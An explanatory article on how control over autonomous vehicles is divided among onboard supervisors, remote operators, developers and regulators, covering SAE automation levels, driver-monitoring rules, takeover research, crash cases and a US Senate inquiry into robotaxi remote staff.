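# Who holds ultimate control of autonomous AI systems: human supervision, remote operation and capability revocation

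## What does it mean to control a machine that acts by itself?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Cars, drones, ships and software agents (programs that pursue a goal by taking actions on computers and networks) now do this to varying degrees. One person rarely has sole control over such a system. Someone near the machine can often step in, people at a distance may watch or steer it, the company behind the software can change or withdraw it after sale, and public authorities decide where and on what terms the system may run. Who holds ultimate control depends on how these powers fit together and which of them prevails when they conflict.

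Suppose a woman crosses a town in a car that drives itself but still has a wheel and pedals. A cyclist swerves, and she brakes before the software has slowed the car. A few streets later, the car stops in front of a large object in its lane. A remote operator in an office sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and sends an instruction to proceed. The car then takes a slow road instead of the motorway because it is raining heavily, and the night before, its developer (the company that makes the automated system and controls its software after sale or deployment) switched off motorway driving in heavy rain. The developer did this with an over-the-air update, a change to a machine's software or settings sent over a wireless network. The software is allowed to drive in this town only because a public authority approved it, and the authority could suspend that approval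 next month. The woman, the remote operator, the developer and the authority can all change what the car does.

### Five powers under one word

The word "control" covers at least five different powers, so saying that each of the four has some control explains little. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated driving, strongly discourages using the word. "Control" has several legal meanings that bear little relation to an engineer's control loop, and saying that a driver "does not have control" can wrongly suggest that no human has any authority left.

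The plainest kind of control is *performing* the action, which in a car means steering, braking and accelerating. During the ride the software did nearly all of this, and the woman did it for a second or two. *Overriding* means making the machine do something other than what its software was about to do, as she did with the brake. A remote operator may be able to do this without ever steering. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes "remote intervention", in which an operator starts a safe stop, deactivates the system, or releases a waiting car to continue.

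The operator who dealt with the bag was advising the software. This is usually called remote assistance, in which a person outside the vehicle supplies information or suggests a course while the software keeps driving. In remote driving, that person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle over a data link. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two by where the human input enters the car's software, which senses the surroundings, plans a path and then acts on the plan. Input to the sensing or planning stage is assistance, and the software can still check it, replan or reject it. Input that goes straight to the acting stage is driving. An operator using a steering wheel may therefore still only be assisting, since the car may treat the wheel's movements as suggestions. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an assistant who marks an area as drivable may cause the software to disregard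 an object it had detected. If the car thereby leaves the conditions it can handle, its own collision avoidance is no longer reliable.

*Permitting or withdrawing* the function is a different kind of power, because it settles whether the software may drive at all. The developer used this power on the motorway function, and the woman has a small share of it because she chooses whether to switch the system on. Capability revocation means withdrawing a function remotely, through software, from machines or users that already have it. The last kind of power is *setting the rules*, which an authority does for every company and a developer does for its own machines. SAE International leaves it to the manufacturer to determine a feature's level of automation, the conditions in which it works and its proper use.

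None of this determines who is accountable for the outcome. SAE International describes its roles as technical rather than legal, and assigns them according to how the system is designed, regardless of what people actually do. A driver who ignores the road while using cruise control is still the driver, and someone who must be ready to take over still has that role after falling asleep. Both have in effect given up control of the car but kept their duty. Conversely, a developer's update may control how a car behaves in a crash that nobody at the company sees, and whether the company is accountable depends on local law.

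The times below are orders of magnitude. Only those for the person inside are based on the SAE text, which refers to "split-second reactions" in steering and braking and "at least several seconds" for a handover. The others are estimates based on what each party has to do before it can act.

| Party | Performing | Overriding | Advising the software | Permitting or withdrawing | Setting the rules | Time to act |
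|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person inside | When driving or after taking over | Usually; some designs delay or exclude it | Hardly | Switches the system on for this trip | No | Fractions of a second if attentive; several seconds if not watching |
| Remote operator | In remote driving | Can stop or deactivate one car, if the system allows it | In remote assistance | Can release one waiting car | No | Seconds |
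| Developer | Only through software written earlier | Not in the moment | Through maps and updates | For one car or the whole fleet | For its own machines | Hours to days |
| Public authority | No | A police officer can signal to the car | No | Grants, limits or suspends approval | For all makers | Weeks |

Going down the rows, reach grows and speed falls. This is partly because those with wider reach have less direct information. The woman sees the cyclist, while the authority learns of him from a report, if at all. Mistakes can also do more harm when reach is wider. A needless stab at the brake disturbs one street, but a faulty update reaches every car that installs it, so a careful developer tests it first, and an authority that takes a product off the road will normally want grounds that survive a challenge. Some cars will also be in tunnels or in the fast lane when the order arrives,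 and each needs a safe way to stop or hand over control. The pattern has exceptions. For example, a developer that built and tested an off switch in advance can act much faster than one that has to write new code.

Slow parties still have meaningful control, however, because they exercise most of it beforehand. If the developer has restricted the software to dry roads, and the software enforces that limit, the developer's decision is effective even in the half-second when nobody at the company could have reacted.

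### What the levels of automation assign to whom

SAE's six levels describe how much of the driving a system leaves to a person. The current edition dates from April 2021. The International Organization for Standardization publishes a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which is marked for revision in its catalogue.

The levels are based on the *dynamic driving task*, which is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, changing speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes choosing a destination or departure time. At Level 0 a person performs the whole task, even if automatic emergency braking briefly intervenes. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed on a sustained basis.

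At Level 2 the system handles both, but it recognises only some of the events on the road. The driver has to watch the road and the system constantly and take over at once when necessary. This driver is an *onboard supervisor*, which Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) requires. At Level 3 the system performs the entire task and the person may stop watching, but remains a *fallback-ready user*, someone qualified to drive who will respond to a request to intervene or to an evident fault such as a burst tyre. At Level 4 the system needs neither, as long as it stays within its intended conditions, because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Level 5 removes the restriction on conditions.

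A person can have less power to override the system at higher levels of automation. Up to Level 3, the system must disengage immediately when the person asks to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, SAE International permits a delay, for instance in a tight curve or in a convoy with small gaps between vehicles, and a manufacturer may exclude human takeover altogether to reduce the risk of a crash. In a car without pedals, the passenger may have only an emergency stop lever.

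A car's level of automation also depends on the kind of remote help it receives. According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), a driverless car that relies on remote driving to get past an obstacle is Level 3, while one that receives instructions and carries out the manoeuvre itself is Level 4. In *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, Hans and Walter (2025) classify the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox as using remote assistance rather than remote driving.

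SAE International concedes that no test can establish a system's level. The manufacturer assigns the level to reflect what it intended, so a Level 4 prototype counts as Level 4 even with a test driver at the wheel. The level therefore describes which duties the design gives to the human, but doesn't measure how well anyone performs them.

Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, add that people read the levels as a ranking, although SAE calls them only categories, and that the scheme makes little allowance for driving shared by human and machine. Their data come from a workshop of only seven experts, but the same complaints recur across the literature they review. They also cite a survey, taken before the first Level 3 car reached the European market, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car.

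The technical term for "intended conditions" is *operational design domain*. It covers the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other circumstances in which the manufacturer designed a system to work. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour. Every condition must be met, so a dry road at night is outside that vehicle's domain. A system's level shows little about its abilities unless the domain is also known. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. The domain is also a means of control. Level 3 and 4 systems must monitor its limits and prevent their own use beyond them, so whoever sets those limits restricts every car at all times. A company may set them for reasons of revenue or risk rather than technical ability.

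When a system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, either a person or the system must end the trip safely or continue driving. The *minimal risk condition* is the stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 3, the fallback-ready user decides whether this state is necessary and may keep driving instead. At Level 4, the system must be able to reach it without human help, for example by pulling onto the shoulder or stopping in its lane.

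"Minimal" is relative to the circumstances, and a car that has stopped in a live lane is still a hazard. The car also needs software that works well enough to reach the condition. After a total loss of power, it can at best fall back on a cruder mechanism that stops it where it is. Hans and Walter point out that software can often resume driving after a stop, but sometimes it cannot, and the car stays stranded until a person helps.

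### Why a human presence is not enough

One response is to require a human somewhere in the arrangement, as militaries have tried with automated weapons. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* gives reasons to think this requirement is too loose. The operator has little time and sees only what the system displays, and the display can bias the decision. People also tend to accept whatever the machine proposes. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that some systems act faster, and in more places, than any supervisor can follow.

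The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of that debate. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave it a philosophical basis drawn from work on free will and moral responsibility. The account has two conditions.

The *tracking* condition requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Later work on driving widens this to everyday intentions. In the example from *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), a driver who wants to change lanes smoothly should get a lane change that she considers smooth, even if nobody is pushing a pedal. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* stresses that the theory is mainly about whether behaviour varies with people's reasons, and much less about whether a person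 is causing each movement.

The *tracing* condition requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one human, among those who design or use it, who has a proper moral understanding of it. An onboard supervisor who doesn't know what her car cannot detect fails this condition, even if she is holding the wheel. A driverless car could in principle meet both conditions if it brakes for the cyclist as people would want and an engineer who set its limits understood what they meant for the cyclist. On this view, human presence in the car is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for control.

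The account doesn't settle whose reasons count when they conflict. The woman in the car may want to arrive quickly, the cyclist wants room, and the authority wants the speed limit kept. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians and decision-support software, notes that deciding whose reasons count means deciding which norms the system should follow, and that is no longer an engineering question.

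Methods for measuring meaningful human control are also at an early stage. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reports a lack of methods that directly test whether the interaction between driver and car supports such control. The study was designed to test this in a driving simulator, where participants overtook on a two-lane road with partly automated steering. It combined their behaviour with questionnaire answers and their own comments. It covered only the driver, and not the remote operator, the developer or the authority.

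## How much control does a supervisor on board have?

A driver who supervises an automated system can overrule it at any moment by braking, steering or switching it off. Whether she does so in time depends on what she has noticed, and she has little reason to keep looking when the system has driven well for hours. Carmakers therefore add driver monitoring, which uses cameras and sensors to check whether she is attentive and able to take over.

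### How the car checks its driver

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) set out detailed public rules for these checks in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The regulation covers "driver control assistance systems", UNECE's name for Level 2 systems. The timings below come from the original text, under which drivers are expected to keep their hands on the wheel.

The system is off whenever the driver starts the car, and she has to switch it on deliberately. It then activates only if she is in the driver's seat with her belt fastened and the monitoring is working. Older cars did not always enforce these conditions. Carrier Management (2021) reported that engineers at the US product-testing organisation Consumer Reports had operated a Tesla with nobody in the driver's seat, and that the car gave no warning.

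While the vehicle is moving, the system tracks the driver's hands and eyes. It treats her as disengaged if she takes both hands off the wheel or looks away from whatever matters for driving at that moment. Looking at the instrument panel counts as looking away. To count as attentive again, she must look back for at least 200 milliseconds. Because she could exploit this by glancing up every few seconds, manufacturers must also deal with repeated short glances away, for instance by requiring a longer look back.

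If she keeps looking away, the warnings escalate. The times in the table are upper limits for speeds above 10 km/h, and a manufacturer may warn sooner or skip a stage.

| Latest time after the driver looks away | Required response | Distance covered at a steady 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | A request to look at the road | 139 m |
| 8 seconds | A stronger request, with sound or vibration | 222 m |
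| 13 seconds | An instruction to take over immediately | 361 m |
| 18 seconds | The car starts a safe stop | 500 m |

The car's first request to hold the wheel must come within five seconds of the driver letting go, or within ten if the camera confirms that she is watching the road. A stronger request follows within ten seconds, and if she still doesn't respond, the car must begin to stop within ten more.

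On a motorway, a car with an assisted lane-change function must be able to move to a slower or emergency lane as it stops, if it can do so safely. As a last measure, the manufacturer must prevent the driver from reactivating the system until she restarts the car. This lockout must apply, at the latest, after the car has had to start a second such stop. The minimum penalty is mild, but a manufacturer can impose a longer lockout.

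Tesla's supervised system follows the same pattern but lets the driver take her hands off the wheel. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that approved it in April 2026, says sensors check whether her eyes are on the road and her hands are free to take the wheel. If she is inattentive, the car warns her and eventually disables the system temporarily.

Five seconds is a long time to look away in ordinary driving. *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (Klauer et al., 2006) analysed a year of recordings from 100 cars in the United States and found that glances away from the road totalling more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Those drivers were steering for themselves, so the figure doesn't apply directly to a car that keeps its lane and brakes for traffic, but it does apply when the software makes a mistake.

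### How long it takes to take over

At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 metres every second. If the driver needs two seconds to recognise a problem and act, the car travels about 56 metres before she brakes. Hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, adds another 48 metres, so the car stops after roughly 104. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres on either side. If a steering error makes it drift sideways at half a metre per second, it crosses the line in 1.7 seconds, before the driver has acted.

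Two seconds is fairly quick for a takeover. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, most of them in simulators. The averages ran from 0.7 seconds to almost 20, with a mean of about 2.7. People took longer when they had a phone or tablet in their hands, and reacted faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. This effect of practice makes the results harder to apply to real drivers, who may go months without a serious takeover.

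Some drivers also take much longer than average to resume control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to take over when nothing dangerous was happening. They typically needed about four and a half seconds, or six if they had been reading, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A designer who allowed only the average time would have left many of them without enough. The drivers had little reason to hurry, so these times are a better measure of a comfortable handover than of reactions in a crisis.

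A supervisor who responds quickly may still respond badly. In *"Take Over!"*, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave simulator drivers five or seven seconds' notice of an obstacle. The drivers with five seconds acted sooner but generally handled the situation worse.

Most of these experiments measure how people respond to a request. An onboard supervisor often gets no request because the software hasn't detected its own mistake, so she must notice it herself. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) tested something closer to this. On a test track, 76 people supervised a highly reliable car for about half an hour. The car then headed for a stationary car or a garbage bag without reacting. Twenty-one people (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. The researchers had told participants about the system's limits, and attention reminders had kept their eyes on the road and hands on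 the wheel. Those who crashed apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

The Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) points out that in hands-off driving, the driver has to get her hands on the wheel before she can take over, while the system may be turning it and she is still watching the traffic. Some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that is harder to grip. The software can also react faster than a person, so the driver needs to have anticipated any sudden mistake it makes.

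### What happens to attention after weeks of use

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, has lent people cars and filmed the drivers to see what they do once a system has become familiar. A half-hour test is too short to show this.

In *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues followed 20 volunteers in Massachusetts. Ten drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed, and ten drove a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control, which controls only speed. After a month with Pilot Assist, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. They were also over 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. The comparison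 between the two systems is limited by having only ten drivers in each group.

The institute's later work on Tesla's Autopilot shows more clearly how warnings affect drivers. Fourteen people drove a little over 12,000 miles with the system on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. About half came when a driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to register. Drivers usually responded quickly, and after the first week the number of warnings that escalated fell by more than half. The drivers had learned to satisfy the sensor, but as the weeks went by they also spent more time looking away from the road or doing other things around the time of a warning.

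These were small groups of volunteers in older cars, and their version of Autopilot checked attention through movement of the steering wheel. Drivers are less likely to pass a gaze-tracking camera's check by accident, so the rates probably don't hold for current cars. The habituation is more likely to carry over, because it comes more from the car's good performance than from the type of sensor. In a 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 regular users, 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, even though Super Cruise used a camera to check their gaze. The figure was 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

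In 2024 the institute rated the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems on the market and judged one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. Its criteria included whether a system detects that the driver has turned away, how quickly it warns her and whether it locks her out of the automation.

### Drivers filmed asleep

Sleep is the extreme case of inattention. In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, asked the US Department of Transportation and its road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to act on Tesla drivers sleeping at the wheel. His office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026) summarises the request, which relied on an NBC News investigation. NBC had identified 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas,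 17 of them posted in 2026. Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's cabin camera with the lens covered or the driver in sunglasses, and what findings would lead it to treat the driver monitoring as a safety defect.

He also objected to a message that Teslas had reportedly begun to display: "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". The message encouraged people to supervise the system just when Tesla's own sensors indicated that they were less fit to do so. NHTSA raised the same concern in questions to Tesla, saying that promoting the system to drowsy drivers was inconsistent with Tesla's manuals.

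The footage shows only that the attention checks can fail. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, describes owners who defeat the camera with sunglasses, doll heads or photographs of themselves. Police in California had issued 13 citations, and one owner told NBC that he sleeps while the system drives: "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." Tesla had already recalled about 2 million cars in 2023 to improve the checks, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*.

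Single clips are weaker evidence. InsideEVs reported that a woman in one widely shared "sleeping" video replied that her eyes were open. Carscoops could not tell whether a car in another clip was running Full Self-Driving or the simpler Autopilot, and CleanTechnica (2026) warned that a clip it published might be fake. Descriptions of the 43 videos also differ. Popa writes of drivers "asleep or otherwise distracted", while the congressman mentions only sleep.

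The 43 videos can't be used to estimate how often drivers fall asleep. Most sleeping drivers pass no one with a camera, some clips may be staged, and a clip counts only if somebody posts it and a journalist finds it. NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility covers about 3.2 million cars, which works out to one video for every 74,000 cars, but for these reasons that ratio doesn't measure how common sleeping is. The 17 videos from 2026 could reflect more sleeping, more cars with the system or more people looking for such scenes.

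Estimating how often drivers fall asleep would require a random sample of trips and a count of how many times per hour drivers' eyes stayed closed for more than a few seconds. It would also require the same count for manual driving, because people fall asleep in ordinary cars too. Without automation, a driver who falls asleep soon leaves the lane. An automated system may prevent a crash, but it may also let the driver sleep for much longer. Tesla's cabin cameras could collect this data. Krishnamoorthi asked NHTSA what Tesla had told the agency about how often drivers sleep at the wheel.

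### Two crashes in which control and blame came apart

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the onboard supervisor, was alone in the car.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier movements with each change, so it never predicted her path correctly. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to prevent needless hard braking. The alarm sounded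 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

Vasquez had been looking down at her phone until about a second before the crash. The investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and a failure to address their complacency. The company had cut the crew from two people to one, and managers rarely checked the video recordings of operators.

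Prosecutors charged only the operator, Vasquez, after announcing in 2019 that they saw no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She had the power to brake and failed to use it, but Uber had decided how the software would treat a person crossing the road, whether a second safeguard would operate and how closely anyone would monitor her.

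The Benavides case divided the blame differently. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed. UNECE requires this override in the systems it regulates. Drivers need it to speed up out of danger, but it also lets a distracted driver cancel the braking by accident.

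In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla oversold Autopilot and let people use it on roads it was not designed for. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal. At the end of that month, it asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

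McGee had far more power over his car in the last seconds before the crash than Tesla did, and the jury held him mainly responsible. It still found Tesla partly at fault for decisions made years earlier about where the system would run and how it would handle an inattentive driver. Investigators criticised the equivalent decisions in the Tempe case, but no charge resulted from them. The difference is largely due to the type of proceeding, because a civil jury can split fault by percentage, while a criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant committed an offence.

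### Safety monitors in robotaxis

Robotaxi companies also put supervisors on board during testing, usually behind the wheel. Tesla instead began its service in Austin, Texas, in the summer of 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. A monitor in that seat can't reach the pedals, so his power to override the car depends on the stop control the developer has given him. Still, a test rider reports in Bloomberg's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025) that the employee in the front seat had to intervene when a robotaxi made an error.

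In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced that robotaxis were driving with "no safety monitor in the car". The news site Electrek reported, according to Futurism, that employees seemed to be following the robotaxis in other cars for the whole trip. An employee following behind can see the traffic but little of what is happening inside the robotaxi or just ahead of it. Without a wireless stop command, the employee can only call for help and be the first to reach the car.

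Whether the front seats are empty therefore matters little in judging how autonomous the service is. It would be more useful to know how often a monitor steps in, wherever he sits, and what would have happened if he had not.

### Is supervision a task that people can do?

The argument for supervision is that people and software make different mistakes. A driver may recognise a flooded road or a police officer's gesture that the software has misread, while the software tracks the car in front without fatigue. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman et al., 2019) examined thousands of occasions on which owners took back control, and found that they generally remained alert enough to handle difficult situations. These owners were early adopters, and the system's frequent mistakes gave them good reason to stay alert.

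Finland's regulator, Traficom, accepts much of this argument. Its overall view of Tesla's system is positive, and it says the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver. But it also describes monitoring and intervention by the driver as the system's "primary means of risk management". Traficom's approval therefore depends on whether drivers can monitor the system and intervene on Finnish roads, with their bends, hills and ice.

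The opposing argument is that people supervise software less well as it improves. Suppose that a system makes one dangerous error every 1,000 kilometres and its driver catches 99 in 100. One error gets through every 100,000 kilometres. Engineers then improve the software so that it errs only once every 10,000 kilometres. If the driver now trusts it and catches only 90 in 100, one error still gets through every 100,000 kilometres. These numbers are invented, and the disagreement depends on how fast errors actually become rarer and how fast attention declines in response.

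Psychologists have long known that people get worse at monitoring the longer they do it. During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, as a stand-in for watching a radar screen, and found that they missed more of them after the first half-hour. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, applies the point to cars in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), arguing that people are ill-suited to monitoring a complex machine for long periods and then intervening in a split second.

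Crash statistics have not yet shown that supervised automation is safer than ordinary driving with good safety equipment. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, though those findings predate the newest systems. Automatic emergency braking cuts rear-end crashes by about half, according to IIHS. With emergency braking, the person drives and the software watches for mistakes, so each does the part that suits it better, but the driver gets none of the comfort that people buy partial automation for.

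Driver monitoring makes effective supervision more likely but doesn't guarantee it. It can interrupt a long lapse in attention, and a driver who knows that she may lose use of the system has a reason to look up. Its main weakness is that it measures the eyes. UNECE concedes in its own regulation that such systems cannot directly detect a driver whose mind has wandered. The people who crashed on Victor's test track while looking straight at the obstacle would have passed a gaze check. UNECE's *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026) sets separate rules for equipment that detects signs of fatigue and warns the driver, though a warning that wakes her doesn't relieve her fatigue.

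Regulators are relying more on the gaze check. UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the adoption of further amendments to Regulation 171. According to ETSC, the new rules let a car start a manoeuvre such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. The driver may take her hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere.

When the responsible working party discussed the amendments in January 2026, Norway's representative welcomed the stronger monitoring but worried that hands-off use brought these systems too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough. According to UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the chair of the drafting group replied that each round of amendments added new uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies.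 The working party's chair said it would welcome safety data from all delegations.

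## What can a remote operator do?

A remote operator is suited to problems that don't need a quick reaction, such as a blocked lane or an unclear road closure. The operator sees the road only through the vehicle's cameras, usually joins after the vehicle has slowed or stopped, and in most fleets cannot apply the brakes. A driver watching the road, by contrast, can brake within a second or two of seeing a hazard.

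### Watching, advising and driving

Besides remote assistance and remote driving, remote staff do *remote monitoring*, in which a person follows one or more vehicles on a screen and can send help but gives the driving software no input.

Companies combine these differently. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey in a letter that its remote specialists can advise a truck but can't drive it. Aurora added that hackers can't drive a truck remotely either, because it accepts no steering or braking commands from outside. Zoox's staff monitor its robotaxis and give advice when a vehicle requests it. Waymo's staff don't monitor cars continuously and respond only to requests.

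Tesla gives its remote operators more power. They can nudge a robotaxi a short distance forwards or backwards, restart its systems and change its route. As a last resort, they can drive it, to move a badly placed car without waiting for a police officer or a Tesla employee to reach it. Tesla told Markey that an operator can take direct control only at 2 mph or less and can't then exceed 10 mph. Elsewhere in the same letter, Tesla says the car must be stationary first.

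That wait can matter, as it did at the scene of a shooting in Austin, where a police officer had to get into a Waymo and drive it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). If operators cannot drive a car remotely, an intruder has less to exploit, but the car may block a street until somebody arrives on foot.

Waymo has built one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops beside the shoulder of a fast road, an agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only Waymo's Event Response Team, senior agents in the United States who handle crashes and other emergencies, could move a stopped car this way. Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that the team had used the tool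 only in training.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the company has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", even though they aren't full teleoperators. His disagreement with Waymo is partly about words. The practical question is how much a car's behaviour changes when a remote person gives a different answer.

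### One call for help

When the software can't interpret something with enough confidence, the car slows or stops and sends a request. At Waymo, a dispatch system matches the request with an available agent certified for that type of question. The question may be as simple as whether a passenger has left the cabin dirty, or it may require the agent to find a path around an obstacle.

The agent can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras (Waymo, 2024). Meanwhile the software keeps driving or keeps the car still, and Waymo says it resolves the question itself in the vast majority of cases. Otherwise the agent answers, on average within "a matter of seconds" of the request, and moves on to the next car.

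The software then compares the answer with what its sensors show. In one of Waymo's videos, an agent suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter the path. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make room. The agent then proposes that the car rejoin the road, and it does.

Motional, another robotaxi company, has the car propose a plan for the remote agent to approve or replace. If a car is stuck behind a busy pick-up area, the agent might suggest making two lane changes to go around it. If an object enters the new path, the car stays where it is despite the agent's suggestion.

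Remote staff have other duties after a crash. In January 2026 a Waymo in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road between stationary cars. The car was travelling at 17 mph and braked without remote help. No remote agent could have reacted in time to prevent the collision. The girl reported minor injuries. An agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, which cleared the lane, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

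### What seven companies told a senator

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office asked follow-up questions and published the results on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The investigation relied on what the companies chose to disclose.

| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way latency | Where they work |
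|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Not given | Texas and Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | Michigan |
| Motional | Approve plans or suggest paths | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Nevada |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | United States |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, drive at up to 10 mph | Not given | Texas and California |
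| Waymo | Advise and suggest paths; 2 mph tool for emergencies | Median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
| Zoox | Advise and suggest paths | 333 ms at worst | United States |

All seven companies refused to say how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo argued that a raw count of requests means little, because the software resolves most of them before an agent replies, and that the numbers are trade secrets. May Mobility objected that companies count remote sessions differently, so the figures could mislead.

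Both objections to a bare count have some merit. But Markey also asked what proportion of sessions ended with human input that changed the car's driving plan. Waymo's main complaint was that the count included requests the software resolved alone, and this figure would leave those out. A common definition of a session would address May Mobility's objection.

Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that this share has since fallen to about 6%. These figures don't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

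Older evidence also leaves it unclear how often remote operators intervene. In the letter that opened the inquiry, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cited a former Waymo operator who reportedly claimed in 2021 to have intervened about 30 times a day. Waymo had publicly reported only 21 disengagements, when the automated system stopped driving, for all of 2020. The two figures may count different events.

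Markey's staff also criticised Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines, who make up about half of its remote workforce. Waymo requires them to hold a Philippine driving licence and trains them in US road rules, but doesn't require a US licence. The other companies employ remote staff only in the United States, and almost all of those staff hold US licences. Working conditions also vary. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility gives its agents a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Zoox says its training meets California's requirements for remote staff, but no federal standard covers the work.

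Waymo published its defence, *Advice, not control* (2026), on the day it replied to Markey. The company said that its agents give advice that the software may reject, and that it does not rely on remote drivers. It had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

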